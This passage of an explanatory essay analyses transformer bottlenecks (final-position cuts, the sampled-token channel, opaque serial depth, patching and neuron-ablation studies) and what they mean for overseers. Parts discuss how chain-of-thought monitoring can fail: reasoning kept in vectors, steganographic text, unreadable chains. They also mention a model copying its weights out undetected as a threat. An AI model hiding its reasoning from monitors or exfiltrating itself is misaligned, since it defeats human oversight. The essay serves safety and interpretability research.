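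Mixing working and failing parts causes trouble as soon as one component serves both purposes. Suppose that K supplies knowledge for the harmful task, R triggers refusal, and S recognises what the request is about. The task needs K and S, and refusal needs R and S. With lower-case letters again standing for failures, the harmful output H occurs if

H = (¬k ∧ ¬s) ∧ (r ∨ s) = ¬k ∧ ¬s ∧ r

Removing R produces the harmful output, but removing both R and S prevents it. The combined tree is therefore not monotone, even though each separate tree is.

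The separate trees also show why ablating S is risky. Because {S} is a minimal cut set in both, ablating S stops this harmful task but also disables refusal. If the model can carry out another harmful task without S, it will no longer refuse that task.

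## Bottlenecks that the transformer architecture guarantees

Finding most bottlenecks takes experiments, but the transformer architecture guarantees a few in every standard model, regardless of training, because it rules out some connections.

### Cuts within one forward pass

The forward pass can be drawn as a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer. Each point is the residual stream at one position after one layer. Information moves straight up when the residual stream carries it to the next layer, and up and to the right when an attention head copies it from an earlier position. It never moves left, because heads read only their own position and earlier ones. A set of points is a cut if every path from the input to the prediction passes through at least one of them.

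*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives the standard definition of a transformer, in which the scores for the next token depend only on the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. That vector is therefore a cut in the computation, and a single point of failure for every prediction the model makes. The same is true of the residual stream at that position just before the last MLP, because no attention follows.

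This bottleneck is of little use to an overseer who wants to intervene. Grammar, topic and any harmful plan all pass through the same vector, so intervening there does not by itself limit the change to one of them. The only step left is scoring the vocabulary, so no later computation can respond to the change.

At any layer before the last, a cut made only of points in that layer must include every position. If it leaves one out, information can travel up that position's column, and attention heads in the last layer can move it to the last position. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the cut has order 1,000 at every layer until the last, where it drops to one.

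Information about a particular word is at first confined to that word's position. In "The Colosseum is in", the landmark can affect the prediction only through attention heads at the position of "in", so the outputs of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at that position together form a cut between the landmark and the prediction. Any of these heads could carry the information, so none can be left out of the cut based on the architecture alone.

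No single head or MLP is a guaranteed bottleneck, because each adds its output to a stream that continues without it. If layers replaced the stream instead of adding to it, all the information at a position would have to pass through that position's MLP in every layer. When ablation shows that one head is a single point of failure for a task, the model learned that dependence in training. Trained models may also use far fewer positions than the architecture allows, which patching can reveal.

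### Squashing at the last position

In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) studied how much information from the prompt reaches the final vector at the last position.

*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero et al., 2024) proves a result called representational collapse, which concerns a sequence and a copy with its last token repeated once more. As the sequences grow, their final vectors become arbitrarily close, provided that information about position fades with distance. Attention weights sum to one, so when attention is spread evenly, an extra token among n changes the mixture by only about 1/n. Computers store activations with limited precision, so at some length the two vectors become identical and the model must respond to both sequences in the same way.

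In Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the difference between the vectors came close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Barbero and colleagues also gave Gemini 1.5 strings of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last element. By about 300 elements it had started to answer "one", although it did much better when the zero came first.

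Their second result, on over-squashing, helps explain this difference. The influence of an input token on the final vector is at most a constant times a sum over all the paths between them, where each path counts for the product of the attention weights along it, adjusted for residual connections. For token i of n in a model with L layers, the number of paths is the number of ways to divide n − i steps to the right among L layers:

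C(n − i + L − 1, L − 1)

With three layers and five tokens, the first token has 15 paths, the fourth has 3 and the last has 1. With twelve layers and 100 tokens, the first token has about 4 × 10¹⁴ paths and the last still has one. A token with more paths does not necessarily have more influence, because the weights along those paths may be tiny. The proof also assumes that attention weights do not depend on the input, but in real attention heads they do.

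Barbero and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, only the first token would matter in an infinitely deep model. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models residual connections more fully and finds that whether this collapse occurs depends on how much mixing attention does across all the layers. In 30 combinations of models and datasets, its predictions of each token's influence had about 85 per cent less error than those of methods that ignored residual connections or gave them a fixed weight.

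Language models often use information in the middle of a long prompt less well than information at either end. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of the last tokens to training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) instead derives the whole pattern from the architecture. In its account, causal masking favours early tokens, the residual stream carries the last token directly to the output, and the tokens in between have neither advantage.

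A monitor on the final vector has access to everything that shapes the current token. However, the model may hold information at earlier positions that is missing from this vector, and a later forward pass can retrieve it. Even a perfect reading of the vector therefore covers only one token at a time.

### The only route back to the early layers

After each forward pass, the software samples a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. To avoid repeating work, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions, the vectors that determine where attention heads attend and what they copy.

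The stored vectors might seem to give late layers a second way to pass information to early layers at the next step, but they do not. Heads in layer 40 read only the keys and values that layer 40 computed at earlier positions, and their output goes to the layers above. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such stored information "depth-frozen". They write the earlier states that can influence position t at layer ℓ as

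R(t, ℓ) = {(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}

Here t′ is the position of an earlier state and ℓ′ is its layer. The model never stores the output of the top layer. Information can therefore move through the stored vectors to later positions and higher layers, but never to lower layers. To get from a late layer at one step to an early layer at the next, it has to pass through the sampled token, whose embedding is the input to the first layer.

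In a transformer with L layers, a chain of computation that avoids sampled tokens can pass through at most L layers, however long the text. A chain of M successive layers must therefore pass through at least ⌈M/L⌉ − 1 sampled tokens. The largest model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has 126 layers, so a chain of 1,000 layers must pass through at least seven sampled tokens.

The channel is very narrow. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 128,000). In the 8-billion-parameter version, the residual stream has 4,096 entries at each position. At 16 bits per entry, that is 65,536 bits, the maximum capacity of about 3,900 tokens.

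Both figures are upper limits. A token the model was almost certain to choose carries close to zero bits, and a model may be unable to use most of the bits in a vector. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025), researchers optimised a single input vector until a model could reproduce 1,568 tokens from it. But *Progressive Cramming* (2026) finds that the model doing the reconstruction limits this capacity, and suggests that the vectors may engage relatively fixed circuits rather than hold more densely packed information.

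The sampled token is a bottleneck only for the route from late layers to early ones. The next step also reads all the stored keys and values, so information in the middle layers can influence later predictions without appearing in the text.

### The argument for reading chains of thought

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) uses the sampled-token bottleneck to argue that overseers should read this text. The most severe harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside server undetected, probably require long planning. In long serial reasoning, each step depends on the one before, so the model must store intermediate results for later steps. If the reasoning is long enough, a transformer must write some of these results into the text, where an overseer can read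 them.

Evidence from theoretical computer science supports the claim that some tasks need long chains. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) notes that low-depth circuits cannot solve some problems, including a general form of planning, if widely believed conjectures hold. A single forward pass has limited depth, although it does a lot of work in parallel. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that for any Turing machine (a standard mathematical model of a computer) and any limit on its running time, some transformer can simulate the machine by writing out its steps. The transformer's depth and width need to grow only with the logarithm of the time limit. A narrow channel is therefore enough for very long computations, though the proof does not show that training would produce such a model.

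Brown-Cohen and colleagues also measure how much serial work a model can do without writing anything readable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of simple operations between two interpretable points, such as tokens. Each operation takes at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes log₂ n successive steps. They calculate upper bounds on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, ranging from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

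Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, approximate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where d is the width of the residual stream and S is the length of the text in tokens. For the largest Llama 3 model, with a width of 16,384 and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives 126 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 11,340. Doubling the length of the text adds only 126. Sheffield and colleagues find no open-weight model that uses a chain of thought with a depth above 17,000.

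The argument depends on four conditions. The harmful task must need more serial steps than the model can perform between tokens, and Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. The incriminating part of the reasoning must appear in the text, but a model could write out harmless steps and do the rest inside its forward passes. The text must also mean what it appears to mean, and the architecture must have no other route from late layers back to early ones.

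### Architectures that remove the bottleneck

Developers can add such a route by feeding a vector back into the model. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes Coconut, a modified version of GPT-2 that feeds its final hidden state back in without first turning it into a token. If the largest Llama 3 model reasoned this way for 1,000 steps, its opaque serial depth would rise from about 11,000 to about 11 million.

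Wang and colleagues' full-bandwidth transformer still samples a token at each step, but combines it with the top-layer vector h from the previous step. If e is the embedding of the sampled token, the next input is

W_H h ⊙ σ(W_G e)

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so the token controls how much of each entry gets through. Wang and colleagues point out that feedback does not change the total serial depth of generation, which grows with the number of tokens either way. But in a standard transformer, the chain of serial computation has to pass through a token at least every L layers. With feedback, the whole chain can stay in vectors while the model writes ordinary text, so an overseer who saw only the text might not notice that the bottleneck was gone.

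Removing the bottleneck through feedback improves performance and adds less than one per cent to the computation per token. Models with a billion parameters and this feedback matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and often wrote shorter reasoning. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets every layer read from the same layer and deeper layers at the previous position. In a model with 4 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1 to 47.0 per cent.

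Looped transformers run the same layers several times at each position, so their opaque depth grows with the number of loops but stays limited for each token. The limit disappears if early loops at one position can read keys and values that later loops stored at a previous position, because information can then pass from later loops to earlier ones without going through a token.

Press reports suggest that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think his statement is compatible with Astra being two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. They note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. The cause is unclear, but they say extra depth may be one reason. Their organisation,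 Redwood Research, wants developers to disclose their models' opaque depth and whether the models exchange or store information as vectors.

### Passing through is not the same as being readable

The transformer architecture guarantees that long reasoning passes through tokens, but not that anyone can understand them. Korbak and colleagues expect chains of thought to be readable because models first learn to predict human writing and tend to keep using words in the usual way. Because this tendency comes from training, later training can weaken it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that, in theory, a transformer can hide messages in ordinary-looking text so well that no monitor could detect them.

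*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reading a chain of thought can fail. The text can omit the relevant information, the text can present it in a form that readers cannot easily follow, or the monitor can draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement of it. The sampled-token bottleneck limits only omission, and only when the reasoning is too long for the model to complete between one token and the next.

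Sheffield and colleagues leave legibility out of their measure so that developers can calculate it before training a model. A token counts as a bottleneck if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or trained the model to treat its tokens as some other kind of data. Text still counts even if reinforcement learning has made it unreadable.

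Whether people can interpret a bottleneck can matter more than where it is. DiffusionGemma is a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, passing information between rounds through an intermediate representation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people cannot interpret this representation, but only 1.1 times if they can.

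## Patching by position: where information passes through few tokens

The architecture lets information spread across every position until the last layer, but a trained model may pass the information its answer depends on through far fewer positions. Researchers test this by patching the residual stream at one position and layer at a time and recording how the answer changes. This gives a map of effects by position and layer.

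### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known early maps come from causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). For a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", the method adds random noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer predicts the correct answer. It then restores the clean activation at one position and layer at a time. In this denoising test, restoring activations helped most at the last subject token in the middle layers and at the last prompt token in the late layers.

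The late site was expected because the architecture guarantees it. The early site suggested that the model retrieves facts about the subject while processing the subject's last token.

Later researchers patched in values from a second meaningful prompt instead of using noise. Noise can show that a site helps to recover the answer, but it does not separate the kinds of information that the site may hold. A second prompt can separate them because different kinds of information then lead to different answers. Mor Geva and colleagues (2023) also found that early attention layers at the last position bring in the relation, such as "is in", and later layers then fetch the matching attribute from the subject's last token. On this account, the two sites on Meng and colleagues' map are part of one computation that moves from position to position.

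### Three outcomes at the last position

*Look Before You Leap* (2025) reports the broadest test of this idea. Variengien and Winsor built 15 datasets of retrieval tasks, in which the model has to find an item in its prompt or recall a fact. The tasks cover question answering, translation, factual recall, variable tracking, pattern copying and code reading. They tested 18 open models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters, and kept the 106 model-task pairs with accuracy above 70 per cent.

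Every prompt combines a context, such as a short story, with a request, such as a question about the story. Within a dataset, any request can go with any context. Suppose that the source prompt asks for the city in a story set in Valencia, and the target prompt asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob, who lives in Paris. The experimenter runs the model on the target prompt, but overwrites the residual stream at the last position, after one chosen layer, with its value from the source prompt. The answer depends on the layer:

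| Layer of the patch | Answer | Request used | Context used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Bob | Target | Target |
| Middle | Paris | Source | Target |
| Late | Valencia | Source | Source |

Patching the last position at an early layer has no effect, because that position does not yet hold any relevant information and later layers fill it in from the target prompt. Patching at a late layer copies the source prompt's finished answer. Patching at a layer in between makes the model apply the source prompt's request to the target prompt's story, which gives an answer that neither prompt would have produced alone. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching.

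Three layers mark the boundaries. L1 is the last layer where the target's own answer keeps more than 80 per cent of its normal probability. L2 is the layer where the recombined answer is most probable. L3 is the first layer where the source's answer exceeds 80 per cent. The 80 per cent threshold is arbitrary, and a stricter one would move L1 earlier and L3 later.

On a question-answering task, Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 32 layers, has L1 = 13, L2 = 16 and L3 = 27. The accuracy of the recombined answer jumps from zero to the model's normal level between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor doubt that the model works out the whole request in one layer. They suspect it does much of this at the question's tokens, and that attention then carries the result to the last position.

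In the middle layers, the last position is a bottleneck for the request. After the patch, the source's question determines the answer, even though none of its words are in the prompt. It replaces the target's question, which is still in the prompt and which later layers can still attend to. One patch therefore tests whether the position is both necessary and sufficient for carrying the request. The position is not yet a bottleneck for the whole answer, because the city's name still has to come from the story's tokens.

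The same profile appeared in 98 of the 106 pairs, where the recombined answer reached at least 70 per cent of the normal probability. It appeared in every model, from GPT-2 small to Llama 2 70B. It also appeared when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the patched vector must represent what the question means, regardless of its position or wording. On question answering, the middle outcome generally appeared between 40 and 80 per cent of the way up the model. In Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, the best layer for every task was between 39 and 43.

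The clearest exception was a pattern-copying task in large models. The model sees a sequence of the form A, B, …, A and has to continue it with B. The request is just the repeated token A, and it is simple both to copy that token to the last position and to find what followed it earlier. Variengien and Winsor suggest that large models do both steps redundantly in overlapping layers, so no layer separates them. If so, the task is too easy to have this kind of bottleneck.

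Variengien and Winsor compared the patched runs with ordinary prompts that asked the source prompt's question about the target prompt's story. In Pythia-2.8b, the average contributions of attention heads and MLPs differed by less than 12 per cent between the two, which suggests that the patch triggers the model's normal retrieval process. They also used request-patching to make models ignore misleading instructions inserted into a story.

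### One position, many different heads

The components involved in the bottleneck at the last position vary from prompt to prompt. For each question-answering prompt, Variengien and Winsor listed the heads and MLPs that contributed more than 3 per cent of the total direct effect on the answer. On average, two prompts shared only 18 per cent of these components. Repeating the measurement on the same prompt with fresh comparison prompts gave an overlap of 83 per cent, so measurement error explains little of the variation between prompts.

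Prompts with the same question shared more components, but usually still fewer than half:

| Question | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| City | 23% |
| Character's occupation | 28% |
| Character's name | 33% |
| Season | 43% |
| Time of day | 56% |

Some heads in Pythia-2.8b contribute directly to the answer only for one particular city. A head in layer 20 does so for Valencia, and another does so for Cusco. An overseer who ablated the Valencia head might disrupt answers about Valencia but would probably not affect answers about most other cities, whereas a patch at the last position works for all of them.

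These measurements show which components contribute, but Variengien and Winsor did not test whether each one is necessary. The measurements also show that the choice of parts affects the search for bottlenecks, because the important heads may change with every prompt, while the same position at a given layer can be important across prompts.

Variengien and Winsor also compared the two levels directly. Patching one vector from prompts about a character's name into prompts about the season gave the name a probability of 0.69 and the season almost zero. They then forced every head to attend to the story as it would for a question about the name, without patching the vector, and the name's probability reached only 0.14. They speculate that the late MLPs could still detect the original request and suppressed the new answer.

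### From a shape to a colon

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces a retrieval task through Qwen3-VL-8B, a 36-layer vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text). Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside. The prompt asks, for example, "What is the letter inside the star?", and the model answers after a colon.

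The source and target differ in both image and question, so each kind of information leads to a different letter. Suppose the source's answer is in its fifth panel. If the patch carries the finished answer, the model gives that letter. If it carries only a pointer to the fifth panel, the model gives the letter in the target's fifth panel. If it carries the request for a star, the model gives the letter in the target's star, whichever panel that is in.

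Patching the residual stream at the colon had three outcomes, as in the text-only models. Up to layer 20, at least 99.6 per cent of answers stayed the same. From layer 23 to layer 29, the patch transferred the pointer. From layer 30, it copied the source's letter in at least 95 per cent of cases. Request-patching was rare at the colon because the model has already turned the request into a location by the time any useful information reaches that token.

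It does this earlier, at the word for the shape. Gandikota and colleagues patched every text token at every layer and found the pointer at only one other place, the shape token in layers 16 to 20. Replacing the whole vector there at one layer had a weak effect, but replacing the outputs of 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 moved the pointer in 85.9 per cent of cases. A patch at one layer may do less because the heads write the pointer over several layers, and other heads begin reading it before the writing is finished.

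A second group of heads at the colon fetches the pointer. When these heads could read the patched values only from the shape token, the answer changed in 47.3 per cent of cases. It changed in 9.9 per cent of cases when they could read them only from the question mark, and in at most 0.2 per cent for any other single token.

In the last step, heads at the colon, which Gandikota and colleagues call gaze heads, use the pointer to read the letter from the image. Blocking their access to the image still left 88.2 per cent of answers correct, because tokens between the shape and the colon had also read the letter. Blocking only this backup route left 95.1 per cent correct, and blocking both routes left 2.6 per cent. The two routes are therefore close to a minimal cut set of order two. A false pointer at the colon can still redirect the answer, even though the model usually answers correctly when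 the gaze heads read nothing from the image.

### Months, sums and negation

A position can also carry different quantities at successive layers. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model has 32 layers and a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. They used distributed alignment search, a training procedure that finds a small subspace of the residual stream in which patching changes one chosen quantity. The best subspaces had 8 or 16 dimensions.

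Suppose a patch moves only the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". The model should then answer December, which is two months after October. Feucht and colleagues counted how often the model gave the predicted answer. The offset (the number of months to add) reached the last position at layer 15. Just before the MLP in layer 18, patching the month or the offset produced the predicted answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patching the result now worked almost every time.

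The result at this stage is an ordinary sum. Patching from "six months after August" into a prompt of the form "a+b=" tends to produce 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the model got a question about months wrong, patching still produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The month and the offset have merged after the MLP in layer 18, so an overseer who wanted to change only the month would have to act before it.

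This evidence is narrower than the request-patching results. The method optimises a subspace until patching it has the desired effect, so it shows that the subspace can redirect the answer, but not that the information passes only through that subspace. Feucht and colleagues also chose the last position after preliminary experiments and studied only one model.

Language models process negation in two steps. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions that contain "not". Models often got the negated version wrong by repeating the original answer. Yoon and colleagues analysed only the successes, mainly in Gemma 3-12B, and patched the attention paths between groups of tokens in windows of four layers.

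The direct path from "not" to the last position had an effect of only 1.3 per cent. The main route went first to the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of", peaking at layers 8 to 11. The effect then reached the last position from these and other tokens at layers 22 to 25. By then, negation had shifted the last position in a similar direction across questions. Subtracting the average shift restored the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases, so this direction carries only part of what negation does. Because it is an average, it may miss whatever is specific to each question.

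### Commas that summarise what came before

Information sometimes gathers at tokens whose own meaning is unrelated to it. Curt Tigges and colleagues reported in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) that models collect the sentiment of a passage at punctuation marks and other neutral tokens. Later computation relies partly on these tokens instead of the emotional words. Researchers now often call them summary tokens.

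Gandikota and colleagues found a more elaborate example when several panels contained the requested shape and the model had to list all the letters. After each letter, the comma records how far the list has got. They patched the comma from a source that had already listed two letters, from panels 2 and 4, into the colon of a target that had listed none. The target's matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6, so it could continue in different ways depending on what the comma carried:

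| Information in the comma | Panel the target should use next |
|---|---|
| Two letters written | 3 |
| Panels 2 and 4 finished | 1 |
| Everything up to panel 4 finished | 6 |

Patching the comma at layer 20 made the model continue with panel 6 in 98.4 per cent of cases, so the comma carried a place in the image. Patching the same comma at layers 13 to 18 mostly led the model to panel 3, as it would if the comma carried a count of letters, so a researcher who patched only those layers would have concluded that the model counts.

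At each comma, the model works out its place again from the letters already in the text. A running record passed from comma to comma would soon run out of layers, because each comma can only read what earlier commas computed at lower layers. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the last comma from attending to the last letter, the model wrote that letter again in 67.8 per cent of cases. A similar intervention on photographs made it name the same object twice in 79.6 per cent of cases, so the comma's role extends beyond strips of panels.

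### Rhymes at the line break

Writing a rhyming couplet is a harder test, because the model must write several words before the rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary model that breaks activations into features that ideally each represent one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline between the lines. Suppressing these and adding a feature for "green" changed the ending only when the researchers intervened at the newline.

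In 25 other poems, adding a feature for a chosen word at the planning site made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the transcoder missed some features, or the model does not always plan.

Most open models work differently. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, then added it at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Adding it at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, and even in those two it was slightly less effective than at the last word. They conjecture that some information travels from the last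 word to later positions without passing through the newline. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads that help produce the rhyme attend to both the last word and the newline throughout the second line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar conclusion by patching 14 models from three families. Their prompts differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They let the model write the second line and counted how often it took the rhyme from the other prompt. The results below are for patches at every layer of one position, with 100 generated lines for each figure:

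| Model | Rhyme changed by patching the last word | Rhyme changed by patching the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the newline never changed more than 7 per cent of rhymes. The high figures for the last word are less informative, because it is the only word that differs between the prompts, and patching it at every layer is almost the same as replacing it.

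Patching one layer at a time shows when the information moves in Gemma-3-27B. The last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, but its influence dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62, while the newline's influence rose to a peak of 63 per cent at layer 33 (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78). Patching five heads in layers 28 and 30 together recovered about 90 per cent of this peak, but no single head had a measurable effect. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the last word stayed influential at every layer. All these results come from five pairs of prompts.

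Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from the newline. The probes did well in the largest models of all three families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at that position. The probe results alone would have suggested that Llama-3.1-70B plans at the newline.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the newline in small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Replacing the whole residual stream at the newline, at every layer, changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. Adding a strong feature at the newline made the chosen word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme six words later. Jacopin does not think this refutes Anthropic's finding, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and Anthropic found its features by a different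 method.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used feature circuits to study Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to fit it. They were better at planning one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter model represents "accountant" at the last position before it writes "an". The model predicts "an" at that same position, so the plan cannot affect the prediction through any other position.

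### Up the layers and along the text

Across these tasks, a bottleneck is usually one position within a band of layers, and it moves as the computation proceeds:

| Task and model | Earlier site | Later site | Depth at which the later site takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a story, Pythia-2.8b | Probably the question's tokens | Last position | Layer 15 of 32 (47%) |
| Months and hours, Llama-3.1-8B | Tokens for the quantities | Last position | Layers 15–18 of 32 (47–56%) |
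| Negation, Gemma 3-12B | Words for the type of answer | Last position | Layers 22–25 of 48 (46–52%) |
| Rhyme, Gemma-3-27B | Last word of the first line | Newline | About layer 30 of 62 (48%) |
| Letter in a shape, Qwen3-VL-8B | Shape token | Colon | Layer 23 of 36 (64%) |

The architecture explains the direction in which information moves, but not why so much of it passes through so few token positions, or why the transfer between positions often happens around the middle layers.

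Below the band, the information has not yet arrived, and a patch has no effect because the model later overrides it. Above the band, the model has already used the information, so a patch transfers the next result or the final answer instead. An intervention therefore needs the right layer as well as the right position. The right layer depends on what the overseer wants to change, as the month and the sum in Llama show.

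### How much the prompts contribute

Most of this evidence comes from short, fixed-template prompts with one-word answers, and this format alone could produce part of the pattern. The architecture guarantees the late-layer result at the last position, so researchers can learn about training only from the earlier-layer results.

A next-token test also favors the last position at lower layers. Jacopin used prompts that stopped just before the rhyme and added a feature for a different rhyme at each position in turn. The final position was the most effective in all 247 cases with a detectable effect. He then replaced the rhyme feature with randomly chosen features in three set-ups. In 25 of 30 draws, these also affected their own words most at the final position, though the effect was tiny. The location of the peak is therefore weak evidence of where a model decides on a rhyme. The size of the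 peak is more informative, since real rhyme features raised the chosen word's probability to 0.48 and 0.85 in two set-ups, while no random feature raised its own word's probability above 0.003.

Extra influence at the last position could explain a patch that copies the source's answer. Request-patching is harder to explain this way, because it makes the model answer the source's question from the target's story. The pointer results in Qwen3-VL also rule out simple copying.

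In some templated tasks, such as pattern-copying in large models, information also doesn't pass through only a few tokens. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports another example in small transformers trained from scratch on four-digit addition, with 5 per cent of the sums wrong. The last position mattered most for the first digit of the answer, but the models stored the wrong sums they had memorised across several input tokens and intermediate results, so no single earlier token held the information needed to recall them.

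The choice of prompts can make a bottleneck look more complete than it is, because patching shows only the route taken by information that differs between the prompts. Variengien and Winsor excluded tasks that a model did poorly, and Yoon and colleagues excluded questions on which negation failed, so their results don't rule out that a model uses other routes when it makes mistakes.

The tendency for information to pass through few tokens weakens most clearly in longer outputs. For a one-word answer, the model needs the request only once, at one position. When it writes a whole line, every new token can attend to the rhyme word directly, so the information doesn't have to gather at the newline first. In 13 of Ma and Rui's 14 models, the information at the newline had little or no effect. There was even less sign of this gathering in ordinary prose, where their probes predicted a word eight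 tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. The commas in Gandikota and colleagues' lists are evidence that the pattern can persist in longer outputs, but a model writing a list returns to the same question after every item.

Variengien and Winsor leave open whether the separation between request and retrieval holds when the answer has several tokens. The last position changes with each new token, so a patch at the end of the prompt might control only the first word of the answer.

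## Removing one component at a time: heads, neurons and edges

Patching a whole position shows where information passes, but the residual stream there holds thousands of numbers, and many components write to it. An overseer might prefer a smaller target, such as one attention head or one neuron. Researchers test whether a model depends on parts that small by removing them, alone or in small groups, and checking what stops working. Some removals stop the model from producing language at all. Others impair the model on one task and leave the rest mostly intact, which is closer to what an overseer needs.

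### A few neurons that hold up the whole model

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for very small groups of neurons whose removal makes a language model collapse. They tested 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. They counted a model as collapsed once its perplexity rose at least tenfold.

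The search first adds random noise to the embeddings of a 30-token passage 100 times and ranks neurons by how much their activations change. It then sets the top neuron to zero, then the top two, and so on until the model collapses. Qin and colleagues use "neuron" broadly to mean a single entry in the output of one of the model's matrices. Most of the critical neurons are outputs of the down-projection, the matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream.

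Every model collapsed after losing between 3 and 45 neurons, and model size made little difference to the number. Qwen2.5-72B collapsed after losing 3, and Qwen2.5-32B after losing 45. In three of the largest models, scores fell to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For a given model, the search found the same neurons from any starting text of more than ten tokens, in any of five languages.

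The collapse can be sudden. When DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B was asked for the capital of France, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738 with one neuron masked, 0.457 with two and 0.000005 with three. The three neurons are a cut set, but the set may not be minimal, because the search masked the first neuron, then the first two, then all three, and never the third alone. The results could look the same if the third neuron were a single point of failure. Likewise, a set of 45 may contain many neurons that do not matter, because the search keeps every neuron it masks as it moves down the list.

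Qin and colleagues checked every subset in only two models, both small. The table gives the perplexity after the most damaging removal of each size:

| Neurons masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.5 | 13.7 |
| Two | 19.7 | 14.2 |
| Three | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing any smaller subset of the four neurons does not come near a tenfold rise, so in these two models they are a minimal cut set of order four. None of them is a single point of failure, because any one of them can prevent a rise that large when the other three are removed. A smaller cut set could still exist among neurons that the ranking placed lower.

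"Collapse" also covers different amounts of damage. Masking raised Gemma-7B's perplexity from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹, but Qwen2.5-32B's only from 7.4 to 101. When Qin and colleagues instead defined collapse as a hundredfold rise, masking even 1,000 neurons did not collapse Qwen2.5-32B. The order of the cut set depends on how the analyst defines the top event, as in the toy circuit.

### Super weights

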